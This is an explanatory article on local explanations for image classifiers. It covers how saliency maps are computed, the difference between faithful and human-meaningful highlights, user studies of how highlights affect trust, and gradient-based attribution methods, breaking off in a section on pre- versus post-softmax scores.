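# Local explanations for image classification: how they are generated and what makes them human-understandable

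## What a local explanation of an image classification is

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog". A local explanation is an account of why the classifier gave one particular picture its label. It is usually the original picture with the parts that influenced the label highlighted. Researchers build these explanations because most modern classifiers are neural networks, whose arithmetic nobody can follow by hand. A single prediction can take millions of multiplications (Molnar, 2025, *Methods Overview*).

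### From pixels to a label

A computer stores a colour photograph as a block of whole numbers between 0 and 255. *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a set of Stanford lecture slides (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of an 800 by 600 pixel picture with three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, which makes 1.44 million numbers. There is no obvious way to write a rule that picks out pictures of cats from these numbers, so programmers collect labelled pictures and use a training procedure to adjust the classifier's internal numbers, called weights, until it labels the pictures correctly.

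This procedure doesn't specify which properties of a picture the classifier should use. If most cats in the training pictures lie on sofas, then sofas predict the label "cat", and the trained classifier may respond to the sofa. Such a feature, which predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of what makes something a cat, is called a shortcut.

The classifier computes a number, called a class score, for each label on its list. A linear classifier, the simplest kind, computes each score by multiplying each pixel's brightness by a weight, adding up the products, and adding a constant. Li and colleagues work through an example with a picture of four grey pixels. The table shows the separate products in their cat and dog scores.

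| Pixel | Brightness | Cat weight | Adds to cat score | Dog weight | Adds to dog score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 0.2 | 11.2 | 1.5 | 84.0 |
| 2 | 231 | −0.5 | −115.5 | 1.3 | 300.3 |
| 3 | 24 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 50.4 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Constant | | | 1.1 | | 3.2 |
| Class score | | | −96.8 | | 437.9 |

The class with the highest score becomes the label, so a cat-or-dog classifier with these weights would label the picture "dog". Classifiers commonly convert the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax, which raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. In another of the Stanford examples, a cat score of 3.2, next to scores of 5.1 and −1.7 for two other classes, becomes a probability of 0.13. "Class score" can mean the number before or after this conversion. The choice matters a little for explanations,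 because something in the picture can raise the cat probability just by lowering the dog score.

### One picture or the whole model

For this toy classifier, the table is a complete explanation. Pixel 2 contributed 300.3 of the dog score's 437.9 points and lowered the cat score by 115.5. This explanation is local because it holds only for this picture's four brightnesses. The weights alone would be a global explanation, which describes the model as a whole. They give a different impression, because pixel 4 has the largest cat weight but is nearly black in this picture and so contributed only 4 points.

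*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards agency NIST, makes the same distinction between local and global explanations, but also counts an explanation of a subset of a model's decisions as local. Readers often generalize from a local explanation to the whole model without noticing. *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) tested one such generalization on a classifier that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative. In one sentence, the word "memorable" had an importance of 0.48, which suggests that words even more positive than "memorable" should score at least as high. This rule held for 3.1% of the words it covered. Similarly, a highlight on the whiskers in one photograph is poor evidence that an image classifier uses whiskers in general.

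A neural network feeds weighted sums into further weighted sums, with non-linear steps in between, so a pixel's contribution to the cat score can't be read off a single weight. An attribution method gives each pixel or region a number for its importance to a class score. A saliency map is a picture made from those numbers, such as a heatmap, an outline or a set of boxes. *Saliency Maps* (Molnar, 2025) lists "sensitivity map", "pixel attribution map", "feature relevance" and several other names for roughly the same thing.

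A saliency map is computed for a particular class score, so one photograph has a cat map and a dog map. It also answers a particular question, which may not be the one the viewer has in mind. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) separates "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?", and both from questions about a broader group of classes, and finds no consensus on which of these a saliency map should answer. In the toy classifier, the role of pixel 4 depends on the question. It is irrelevant to why the picture got its "dog" score, because its dog weight is zero, but it counts slightly against "dog" beating "cat", because it added 4 points to the cat score.

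Other local explanations show the training pictures that most resemble the new photograph or that most influenced its label. An explanation can also be a counterfactual image, which is a version of the photograph changed as little as possible to make the classifier give it the other label. Some systems explain the label in a sentence, as *CAuSE* (2025) does for classifiers that take in images and text together.

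Highlighting is still the usual choice. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, a review of 68 user studies, calls attribution methods the most common approach for image classification and notes that the paper behind one of them, Grad-CAM, had more than 20,000 citations. Many highlights need only the trained classifier and the photograph, whereas a counterfactual needs software that can turn a cat into a convincing dog, and a written explanation needs a text generator. Highlights also fit over the original image, and people take in pictures quickly (which Molnar counts among the method's strengths), though not necessarily correctly.

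### Sensible to a person, true of the model

Suppose the highlight falls on the cat's face. That seems like a good explanation, but "good" could mean either of two things.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model actually used. Human-meaningfulness is the degree to which a person would accept the highlighted evidence as a reason for the label. Much of the literature calls this plausibility, following work on language-processing systems. For example, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is to humans and criticizes researchers for often confusing it with faithfulness. Phillips and colleagues similarly distinguish "Meaningful" from "Explanation Accuracy". Their "Meaningful" is a weaker requirement than human-meaningfulness because it requires only that the recipient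 understands the explanation. A person can understand that a classifier relied on the sofa in an image and still consider the sofa a bad reason for the label.

An explanation can have either property without the other, which gives four combinations. The cat photographs below are invented.

| | True of the model | False of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible to a person | The highlight covers the ears and muzzle. With those painted out, the cat score collapses. | The highlight covers the ears and muzzle, but the classifier relied on the sofa. With the face painted out, the score hardly moves. |
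| Odd to a person | The highlight covers the sofa, and the classifier did rely on the sofa. The same cat on a lawn comes out as "dog". | The highlight covers a bare patch of wall. The classifier relied on the ears, and painting out the wall changes nothing. |

The two pictures in the top row look identical. A viewer can tell whether a highlight is sensible, but checking whether it is faithful to the model requires changing the model or the image and seeing how the score responds. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by eye, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They conclude that human ratings of explanations should play no part in measuring faithfulness.

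The bottom row has the same problem. Molnar ran a standard network on a photograph of a dog lying behind a book, and the network classified it as "greyhound" with a probability of 35%. The Grad-CAM highlight for that class covered only the area of the book. Molnar says this makes no sense, and I agree that it doesn't as a reason for "greyhound". But the highlight alone can't show whether the network responded to something around the book, or responded to the dog and Grad-CAM showed this incorrectly. People tend to blame the explanation, although it would be more useful to know that the network had responded to something around the book.

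Of the four combinations, Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are sensible but false. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that is unrelated to how the model made the prediction. The judge has less reason to question this explanation than one that looks odd.

Experimental evidence suggests that training can push a model toward this combination. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) pasted small pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and added shortcuts, such as a coloured square in the corner that usually matched the label. They then trained classifiers with an extra penalty when the saliency map highlighted areas outside the garment. The measured importance falling on the garment rose by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy on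 pictures where the shortcut no longer matched the label rose by at most 1.6 points on average. Altering the training pictures, for instance by showing the garment without its surroundings, raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. The penalty therefore improved the maps more than the behaviour they were supposed to describe, although these are small synthetic images and the exact figures will not carry over to ordinary photographs.

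*CAuSE* gives an example of a text explanation that seems odd but may be true. The human-written explanation for one image cited black clouds, while the generated explanation cited the image being black and white, which may be a shortcut the classifier uses. The generated explanation scores badly on resemblance to the human one, but if it is true, it is much more useful for finding out what is wrong with the classifier.

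Real cases are less clear-cut than those in the table. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, requires an explanation to identify every region that substantially influences the output and no others. A highlight can therefore fail by leaving out the sofa or by including the wall, and most will do a little of both. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to be strictly faithful, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They propose assessing how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input, and whether that is enough for the purpose.

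Neither property depends on whether the label is right. A classifier can label a cat as a dog because of its floppy ears, and a highlight on the ears would then be a faithful explanation of a mistake. Usefulness is also a separate property. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would learn when to trust the model and would make better decisions, although the highlights have no connection to the model's reasoning.

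### Where, not what

Even a perfectly faithful highlight shows only where in the image the evidence lies, not which visual features the classifier used there. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) gives the example of a photograph of a golf ball. The highlight covers the ball, but the dimples and the round shape occupy the same pixels, so no highlight could show whether the classifier used the dimples, the shape or both. A highlighted cat's ear likewise has several features the classifier might have used, such as its pointed outline, the texture of the fur and the colour.

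The problem gets worse when the classes resemble each other. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) describes heatmaps for a bird species classifier. They usually mark the head or upper body whatever the species, so they look almost identical and explain almost nothing about why the classifier chose one species over another. Heatmaps for a cat-or-dog classifier that always responds to faces would have the same problem.

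People guess at what an explanation leaves out, as *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) observes, and their guess may not match what the model used. Similarly, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) argues that a highlight in a text can be faithful and still mislead, because readers assume somebody chose those words for a reason. In an image, a viewer who sees a cat's ear highlighted is likely to conclude that the classifier has a concept of ears.

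A highlight on a medical image can be in the right place even when the model's answer is wrong. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that drafts radiology reports, counts a highlight as a hit when it falls within the reference region for the finding. On one set of chest X-rays, the highlight was a hit in 90.2% of cases but the model's answer was correct in only 61.2%, so hits often came with wrong answers. The report takes the hit rate as evidence that the model's answers are genuinely grounded in the image. That seems too generous, because a hit shows only that the highlight agrees with the reference region, which is a matter of human-meaningfulness. To show that the model depended on that region, one would have to change the region and see the answer change.

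People sometimes cannot tell from a saliency map even which part of an image mattered to the classifier. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) tested this with classifiers trained on photographs that had captions written into them. Fifty online workers looked at saliency maps and judged whether the picture or the caption had mattered more to the classifier. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The picture and caption were in different parts of the image, so a saliency map should have been able to show which mattered more.

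This suggests that anyone who wants to rely on a highlight should first compute the importance numbers, turn them into a picture, and check the picture against the model. Only then should they ask whether it agrees with human reasoning or helps anyone predict what the classifier will do. Repairs come last, because the right fix for an odd highlight depends on whether the classifier or the attribution method is at fault. Experimenters can most easily see how people interpret sensible and senseless highlights by controlling which kind they get, as in a study that used photographs of cats and dogs.

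## An experiment with meaningful and meaningless highlights

*The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) tested whether meaningless highlights lead people to underestimate a classifier's accuracy, even when they have just seen its results. The researchers showed 60 university students labels and highlights that appeared to come from a cat-or-dog classifier. In fact, the researchers had fixed the share of wrong labels in advance and drawn every highlight themselves.

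### Drawing the boxes

The photographs came from Dogs vs. Cats, a public collection on the data-science website Kaggle. The highlights were translucent red boxes. In the "strong" version of a photograph, the boxes covered parts that people use to recognize the animal, such as the eyes, ears, whiskers, snout, paws or tail. In the "weak" version, they covered mostly background, such as trees, or a nondescript patch of fur.

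Nourani and colleagues used drawn boxes instead of running an attribution method on a real classifier, because real highlights vary a lot in how relevant they look and sometimes land on unexpected features. With a real classifier, it would also have been hard to change the highlights without changing the labels, since a classifier that relies on trees makes different mistakes from one that relies on ears. With drawn boxes, two groups could see the same photographs, classified with the same accuracy, and only the boxes would differ. The researchers chose boxes over the more common heatmaps because participants could read them faster.

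Before the experiment, the researchers checked their choice of boxes with 14 people, eight of whom knew some machine learning. These people rated on a five-point scale how well the highlighted areas in each image distinguished the animal. A rating matched if it was positive for a strong image or negative for a weak one, and neutral ratings did not match. When fewer than 80% of an image's ratings matched, the researchers redrew the boxes or dropped the image, and they kept testing the revised images on people. They ended up with 80 images, a strong and a weak version of each of 40 photographs.

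### Forty labels to review, fifty to predict

The system had six versions, each combining an explanation type (none, strong or weak) with an accuracy (95% or 70%). It classified 40 photographs, 20 of each animal, and made 2 mistakes at the higher accuracy and 12 at the lower. Each participant saw only one version, because people have to watch a system for a while before they can judge its accuracy, and a second version could have confused them. The researchers spread the participants who knew some machine learning across the versions.

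Each laboratory session took about half an hour. For each photograph, participants saw the label and, unless they were in a group without explanations, a copy of the photograph with boxes on it. They said whether they agreed with the label and rated how well the highlighted area explained it. These questions were mainly meant to keep participants attentive, but the ratings also confirmed that they found the strong boxes more meaningful than the weak ones (F(1, 35) = 35.37, p < 0.001).

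Participants then looked at 50 new photographs without labels or boxes and predicted whether the same system would classify each one correctly. Implicit perceived accuracy is the share of these photographs on which a participant expected success. Finally, participants estimated the system's accuracy as a number from 0 to 100, which is the explicit measure. The researchers calculated the error in each measure by subtracting the accuracy the participant had seen. Someone who had watched the 95% version and expected success on 40 of the 50 photographs, or 80%, would have an implicit error of −15 points.

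### Weak boxes lowered the estimates

The table gives the results of the statistical tests on these errors. F is the ratio of the variation between groups to the variation within them, so a large F is unlikely to arise by chance. Eta squared (η²) is the share of the total variation in the errors that is associated with the factor being tested.

| Measure | Factor | F | p | η² | Which groups differed |
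|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit (50 predictions) | Explanation type | F(2, 54) = 12.29 | < 0.001 | 0.285 | Weak lower than none (p < 0.001) and lower than strong (p < 0.01) |
| Implicit (50 predictions) | Accuracy seen | F(1, 54) = 7.51 | < 0.01 | 0.087 | 95% lower than 70% (p < 0.01) |
| Explicit (one number) | Explanation type | F(2, 54) = 4.48 | < 0.05 | 0.130 | Weak lower than none (p < 0.05) |
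| Explicit (one number) | Accuracy seen | F(1, 54) = 5.31 | < 0.05 | 0.077 | 95% lower than 70% (p < 0.05) |

Participants shown weak boxes expected the system to fail more often than they had seen it fail. This effect did not detectably depend on whether the system was 95% or 70% accurate.

Strong boxes did not raise the estimates above those of people who saw no boxes. At 95% accuracy there was little room for the estimates to rise, but at 70% there was plenty. With about ten people in each of the six groups, the study could easily have missed a small rise. Still, the results don't support adding highlights to a classifier to impress its users, and odd highlights could have the opposite effect.

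The evidence is weaker for the explicit estimate, where the follow-up test found a difference only between weak boxes and no boxes. The finding that weak boxes do worse than strong ones therefore comes only from the 50 predictions. *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2020), a later paper from the same group, describes the weak-box groups as significantly lower than both other groups on both measures, which is more than the original tests support.

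Relative to the accuracy people had seen, their estimates were also higher for the 70% system than for the 95% system. When asked for a number, people who had seen strong boxes or no boxes often overestimated the 70% system, while estimates for the 95% system were about right or slightly low. The researchers suggest that people may have doubted that anyone would test a system that was only 70% accurate. At 95%, there is also far more room to guess too low than too high.

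The experiment does not establish Nourani and colleagues' conclusion that understanding a system's logic matters more for trust than its record of results. They inferred trust from perceived accuracy, because earlier work had linked the two, instead of measuring it. They also subtracted the accuracy each participant had seen from that participant's estimate, so their analysis cannot show how strongly the record affected the estimates or whether the boxes affected them more.

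The people who saw weak boxes also may not have made a mistake. Suppose a classifier has labelled 38 of 40 photographs correctly, apparently by looking at trees and grass. Because it seems to rely on a shortcut, it is reasonable to expect it to do worse on the next 50, where the trees and grass could be different. Participants were making predictions about new photographs, and there was no real classifier to check those predictions against. "Underestimated" therefore means only that they expected lower accuracy than they had seen. The effect was also larger for the predictions than for the overall estimate, as one would expect if some of them reasoned this way, although the study didn't ask them.

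### What counted as meaningful

The study gives a workable test of whether a highlight is meaningful to humans. A highlight passes if it covers parts of the subject that help distinguish the subject from the alternative, and if people who were not involved in drawing the highlight agree that it does. The rating step is the more valuable part because it replaces the designer's opinion with a count of how many raters agree, and sets in advance how much disagreement is acceptable. It would work equally well on highlights computed from a real model.

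The 80% rule also removed intermediate cases, so participants compared boxes that nearly everyone found sensible with boxes that nearly everyone found senseless. A real saliency map might cover one ear, half the sofa and a strip of carpet. The study doesn't show how much background a highlight can include before people start to rate the classifier lower. It also doesn't separate the two kinds of weak box. A person might accept the texture of fur as some evidence for "cat" because fur is part of the animal, but nobody would accept a tree.

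Wrong labels are a further problem. The 14 raters judged how well the boxes distinguished the animal for a correct classification, but in the 70% groups, 12 of the 40 labels were incorrect. Whether a highlight is meaningful depends on the label it is supposed to explain. A box around a cat's ears, for example, supports the label "cat" but would be a strange reason for the label "dog". The researchers had not checked the boxes against the wrong labels. Ratings of the boxes differed slightly with the system's accuracy, but the difference was not significant (F(1, 35) = 3.27, p = 0.08), and the researchers rightly draw no conclusions from it.

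Cats and dogs are an unusually easy case. Everybody knows what distinguishes them, so 14 people could agree on which boxes made sense. With tumours or beetles, the raters would have to be experts, and they might disagree. The 60 participants, all students, could also see for themselves whether each label was right. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explained classifications of artificial time series instead of photographs, because people who look at images can fall back on their own intuition when an explanation is poor.

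The study used no real model, which is both its strength and its main limit. Müller excluded simulated explanations like these from the review of user studies. Nourani and colleagues' boxes were neither faithful nor unfaithful, because there was no model for them to explain. The researchers warn that a weak highlight isn't necessarily wrong about a model, because a real classifier could well use a patch of grass or an indistinct bit of fur.

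### Odd explanations in other studies

Baer and colleagues cite some studies in which explanations raised trust even when they were incorrect, and others in which nonsensical or inaccurate explanations lowered it. Most of these studies differ from the cat and dog experiment in more than one way, so a different result does not necessarily contradict its findings.

The closest parallel in text is the experiment in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019). Participants identified offensive tweets, first alone and then with a classifier's help, and the analysis covered 286 responses. The classifier was 97%, 76% or 3% accurate. Some participants saw the four words that most influenced the label highlighted in each tweet, some saw four random words highlighted, and some saw no highlights.

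The researchers also checked that the informative highlights showed words the models relied on. When they fed the 97% classifier only the four influential words, it gave the same label as for the whole tweet 98% of the time, compared with 74% for four random words. Because there were only two possible labels, even the words in a useless highlight would produce the same label fairly often.

The table shows the average trust that participants reported in a 19-item questionnaire.

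| Classifier accuracy | Influential words | Random words | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The 76% row resembles the result with cats and dogs. Meaningless highlights lowered trust, and meaningful ones left it the same as with no highlights. For the 97% classifier, both kinds of highlight lowered reported trust, and for the 3% classifier, highlights made no difference. Accuracy mattered more than explanations throughout.

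Participants' behaviour did not always match the trust they reported. With the 97% classifier, participants who saw the influential words highlighted switched from a correct answer to the classifier's wrong one in 36% of the cases where they could have, compared with 17% for those who saw random words highlighted and 6% for those who saw no highlights. The group without highlights reported the most trust but was the least likely to adopt the classifier's errors. Papenmeier and colleagues call this behavioural measure ambiguous, and the classifier was so accurate that each person had very few chances to be misled. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that one measure of trust can represent all the others.

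Random words misrepresent the model and also look senseless, so this experiment can't show whether people reacted to the misrepresentation or the senselessness. The video experiment in *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* has the same problem, although it used a real system. The system answered questions about cooking videos, such as whether a person had cut an orange on a plate. It explained each answer by marking the relevant stretches of video and listing the actions, objects and places it had detected. To make untrue explanations, Nourani and colleagues replaced the real ones with explanations from other questions. They left the answers, which were 80% accurate, unchanged.

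People who saw the swapped explanations agreed with the system less often than people who saw none, and they made more errors themselves because they rejected correct answers. But neither measure of perceived accuracy differed significantly between the groups (F(2, 115) = 0.40 for predictions and 1.9 for the numerical estimate), even though this comparison had about twice as many participants as the study with cats and dogs. The researchers' follow-up therefore did not reproduce the original effect on perceived accuracy. One possible reason is that participants saw the correct answer after every question, which may have kept their estimates close to the system's record.

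The strongest contrary evidence comes from *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020), which used photographs and a real neural network. In the experiment, 1,058 people guessed the ages of people in photographs. Most participants also saw a model's guess, and some saw a saliency map with it. The map came from the model itself, from another model trained to rely on background brightness, or from a random procedure that put the highlights around the edge of the picture, away from the face. The guesses always came from the same good model, so only the maps differed.

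Neither kind of faulty map significantly reduced trust, which the researchers measured by how close people's guesses stayed to the model's. When asked whether the explanations were easy to understand and reasonable, participants rated the model's own maps 5.37 out of 7, the background-influenced maps 5.05 and the random ones 4.71. Some noticed the problem but disregarded it. One wrote that the model did a poor job of recognizing faces, but "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it".

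This doesn't prove that random maps are harmless, because the range of plausible effects included a sizeable loss of trust, equivalent to 1.48 years of age. Odd maps might also matter less here than odd boxes on a dog, for several reasons. Age is hard to judge, and people guessing alone were off by 10 years on average, compared with 8.5 for the model, so it made sense to rely on the model. Participants also received a description of its performance, whereas the students had to work out the accuracy for themselves. And the ratings suggest that many people never saw the random maps as senseless, while Nourani and colleagues had used raters to make sure that people would see their meaningless highlights that way.

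People's knowledge of the subject also affects how much they trust a classifier. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020), 111 people reviewed a simulated classifier of insects and their relatives that was right on only 19 of 40 photographs. The highlights were all sensible, because an entomologist had marked the parts of each animal she would use to identify it. Novices overestimated the system's accuracy whether its mistakes came first or last. People who had studied entomology trusted it much less if the mistakes came first, and one of them said that by the time it improved, "the misidentifications it made were too scandalous".

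The experiment shows how much the students with the cats and dogs benefited from being able to recognize a wrong label. Sensible highlights may have contributed to the novices' overconfidence by making a bad classifier seem better to people who couldn't spot its errors. The experiment can't show whether they did, because every participant saw highlights and all of them were sensible.

A natural explanation for the effect of weak boxes is that people expect a classifier to rely on the animal and lose confidence when it seems not to. *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on violated expectations that used job applications instead of images. The 218 participants read CVs and saw a system's score for how well each applicant suited the job. For three of the six applicants, the score was 40% too low. Participants trusted these scores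 less, and their expectation of a different score statistically accounted for this loss of trust. The result fits the explanation, but participants reported surprise at the score, not at the reasons given for it.

Half of them also saw a bar chart of how qualities such as the final grade and English skills had affected the score. For the wrong scores, the researchers had lowered the bars too, hoping that people would spot the errors when they compared the chart with the CV and saw, say, a good final grade counting heavily against an applicant. Instead, people who saw the charts stayed closer to the wrong scores than people who didn't. The result may differ from that of the red boxes because a box on a tree looks odd at a glance, whereas people have to check the CV to notice that a bar is wrong.

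## Computing importance from gradients

The researchers in the cat and dog experiment drew their boxes by hand, without a classifier. To explain a real classifier's label, software has to compute each pixel's importance from the classifier. Some of the earliest methods use gradients. The gradient of a class score at a pixel is the rate at which the score would change if the pixel changed slightly. If raising a pixel's brightness from 100 to 101 would raise the cat score by 0.02, the gradient there is about 0.02. A negative gradient means that brightening the pixel would lower the score.

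In the four-pixel linear classifier, the gradients are the weights. Each extra unit of brightness in pixel 2 adds 1.3 to the dog score, whatever the picture. In a neural network, the gradients differ from picture to picture, but a program can compute all of them in one pass. It starts at the class score and works back through the network to the image, multiplying the slopes of successive steps. Programmers also use this procedure, called backpropagation, to work out which way to adjust the weights during training.

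### The plain gradient map

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, made saliency maps from these gradients for a network trained on 1.2 million photographs. Each pixel has a gradient for red, green and blue, and they used the largest of the three, ignoring its sign:

importance of pixel i = max over colours of |∂S/∂xᵢ|

Here S is the class score, xᵢ is the pixel's value in one colour, and ∂S/∂xᵢ is the gradient. For very small changes to the picture, a network behaves almost like a linear classifier whose weights are the gradients. The same small change affects the score more at pixels with larger gradients, and Simonyan and colleagues expected these pixels to lie on the object.

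The maps can locate objects to some extent. The researchers used them to do this in a 2013 contest, where their entry had an error rate of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner. However, their network was trained only on labels, without any information about where the objects were.

Up close, though, a plain gradient map is a scatter of bright dots, denser around the object. It also shows how sensitive the score is to each pixel, not how much each pixel contributed to it.

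### Gradient times input

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use two investments to explain the difference between an input's gradient and its contribution to the output. Suppose your capital in ten years will be 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second, and you put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds far more to your final capital if you put it in the second. But the first contributes $105,000 of that capital and the second only $10,000.

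Multiplying each gradient by the input gives the contributions:

importance of pixel i = xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ

For the four-pixel classifier, this reproduces the contributions to each score exactly, apart from the constant. Ancona and colleagues credit the method to *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) and say it was originally meant to make the maps sharper.

The maps are sharper, but Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that some of the sharpness may come from the photograph. A black-and-white edge in the picture can produce an edge in the map even if the gradients have none. A pixel with a value of zero also always gets zero importance, so if the software stores black as zero, the map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. Some programmers first subtract the average training picture from every photograph, as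 Simonyan and colleagues did. Zero then means the average colour, and pixels of that colour disappear from the map instead.

### Guided backpropagation

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) developed guided backpropagation while trying to see what the units inside a network respond to. In *Striving for Simplicity*, they tried an existing technique called the deconvolutional network, which works backwards from a unit to the part of the picture that activates it. The technique did not produce sharp, recognizable images for the higher layers of their network.

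Their repair concerns the network's ReLUs, which are steps that output max(0, z): they pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Ordinary backpropagation stops at any ReLU that output zero for this picture. The deconvolutional network instead stops wherever the signal travelling back is negative. Guided backpropagation applies both rules:

signal passed back = signal received, if the ReLU was active and the signal is positive; otherwise 0

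Suppose a pixel affects the cat score by two routes, each through an active ReLU. Brightening the pixel by one unit adds 6 to the score through the first route and subtracts 7 through the second, because the second ReLU counts against "cat", so the true gradient is −1. Guided backpropagation drops the second route and gives the pixel an importance of 6, although brightening it would lower the cat score. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't compute a true gradient.

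Guided backpropagation discards the negative signals, which produces clean maps that look like line drawings of the object. Smilkov and colleagues found these maps the sharpest of the four kinds they compared, but prone to failure when the background was uniform. In pictures of two objects, the method also seemed the worst at highlighting a different object for each label. It does badly in tests that replace the trained weights with random ones.

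### SmoothGrad

Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the speckle in plain gradient maps came from gradients that change abruptly between nearly identical pictures. They added noise too faint for a person to see to a picture and tracked the gradient of a single pixel. The gradient changed considerably, although the network still classified the picture correctly. The gradient computed from a single picture therefore depends partly on incidental details of its pixel values.

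SmoothGrad makes n copies of the photograph, adds different random noise to each, and averages their maps:

SmoothGrad map = (1/n) × Σ M(x + noise)

M is the map produced by the plain gradient or any other gradient method. The user chooses the number of copies and the strength of the noise. Smilkov and colleagues saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. Noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values usually worked best, though the ideal level varied between pictures. The speckle stays if there is too little noise, but too much makes the map lose the structure of the picture.

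Smilkov and colleagues judged the results by eye on 200 photographs, partly by whether the highlights fell on the object rather than the background. This tests how meaningful the map is to people, not how faithful it is to the network. They acknowledge that the scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision, in which case smoothing them away makes the map less faithful.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) offers another explanation for the smoothness. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually almost the same, so a network that has used one of them gains little from using the next. Adding separate noise to each pixel makes neighbours less similar, which spreads the importance over the whole group. If that is right, a SmoothGrad map partly describes how the network processes noisy images, which may differ from how it processed the original.

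### Saturation and integrated gradients

Averaging over noisy copies does little about a different problem, called saturation. Suppose that x measures how clearly a cat's whiskers show in a picture, and that the cat score is

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The score rises steadily from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. In a photograph with very clear whiskers, x = 2. Making them slightly clearer or fainter doesn't change the score, so the gradient is 0. Gradient times input gives 2 × 0 = 0. SmoothGrad also gives practically 0 unless the noise is strong enough to push x below 1. All of these methods treat the whiskers as irrelevant, although without them the score would be 0.

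The example comes from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, who introduced integrated gradients to deal with it. The user first picks a baseline image x′ to stand for "nothing here", such as a black picture. The program then fades gradually from the baseline to the photograph, computes the gradient at each stage, and multiplies the average gradient by the pixel's total change:

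importance of pixel i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the photograph, and the integral is the average gradient along this path. If the baseline for the whiskers is 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so its average is 0.5. The value of x changes by 2, so the whiskers get an importance of 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the entire change in the score.

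This result illustrates completeness, the property that the importance numbers for all the pixels add up to S(x) − S(x′), the difference between the photograph's score and the baseline's. If a photograph has a cat probability of 0.95 and the black picture has 0.02, the numbers add up to 0.93. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of each number. A region whose numbers total 0.3 accounts for 0.3 of the 0.93 difference, whereas the numbers in a plain gradient map have no meaningful total.

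Completeness also gives users a way to check the calculation. A program can't compute the gradient at every point on the path, so it uses a limited number of steps. In the whisker example, where the right answer is 1, evenly spaced steps ending at the photograph give these results:

| Steps | Importance of the whiskers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.80 |
| 25 | 0.96 |
| 125 | 0.99 |

With a single step, integrated gradients is the same as gradient times input. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum of the importance numbers within 5% of the correct value. They advise checking this sum and using more steps if it is wrong.

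But a correct total doesn't prove that the method has divided it correctly. A map that assigned the entire difference to one corner pixel would also be complete. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the score is the smaller of two inputs, one rising from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients gives the first input all the credit because it is smaller all along the path. Another method, which switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over both orders, gives each input half. Both methods are complete, and the researchers concede that preferring one seems "somewhat subjective".

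*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) describes DeepLIFT, which also deals with saturation. It compares each unit's activity on the photograph with its activity on a reference picture, and needs only one backward pass. Ancona and colleagues found that it approximates integrated gradients well in most of their tests and is faster. Its drawback is that it can produce different maps for two networks that give identical outputs for every picture but are wired differently inside.

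### Before or after softmax

All of these methods need a class score to explain, and the user can choose the raw score or the probability that softmax makes from it. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work out how the two are related. With only two classes, their formula reduces to:

gradient of cat probability = p(cat) × p(dog) × (gradient of cat score − gradient of dog score)

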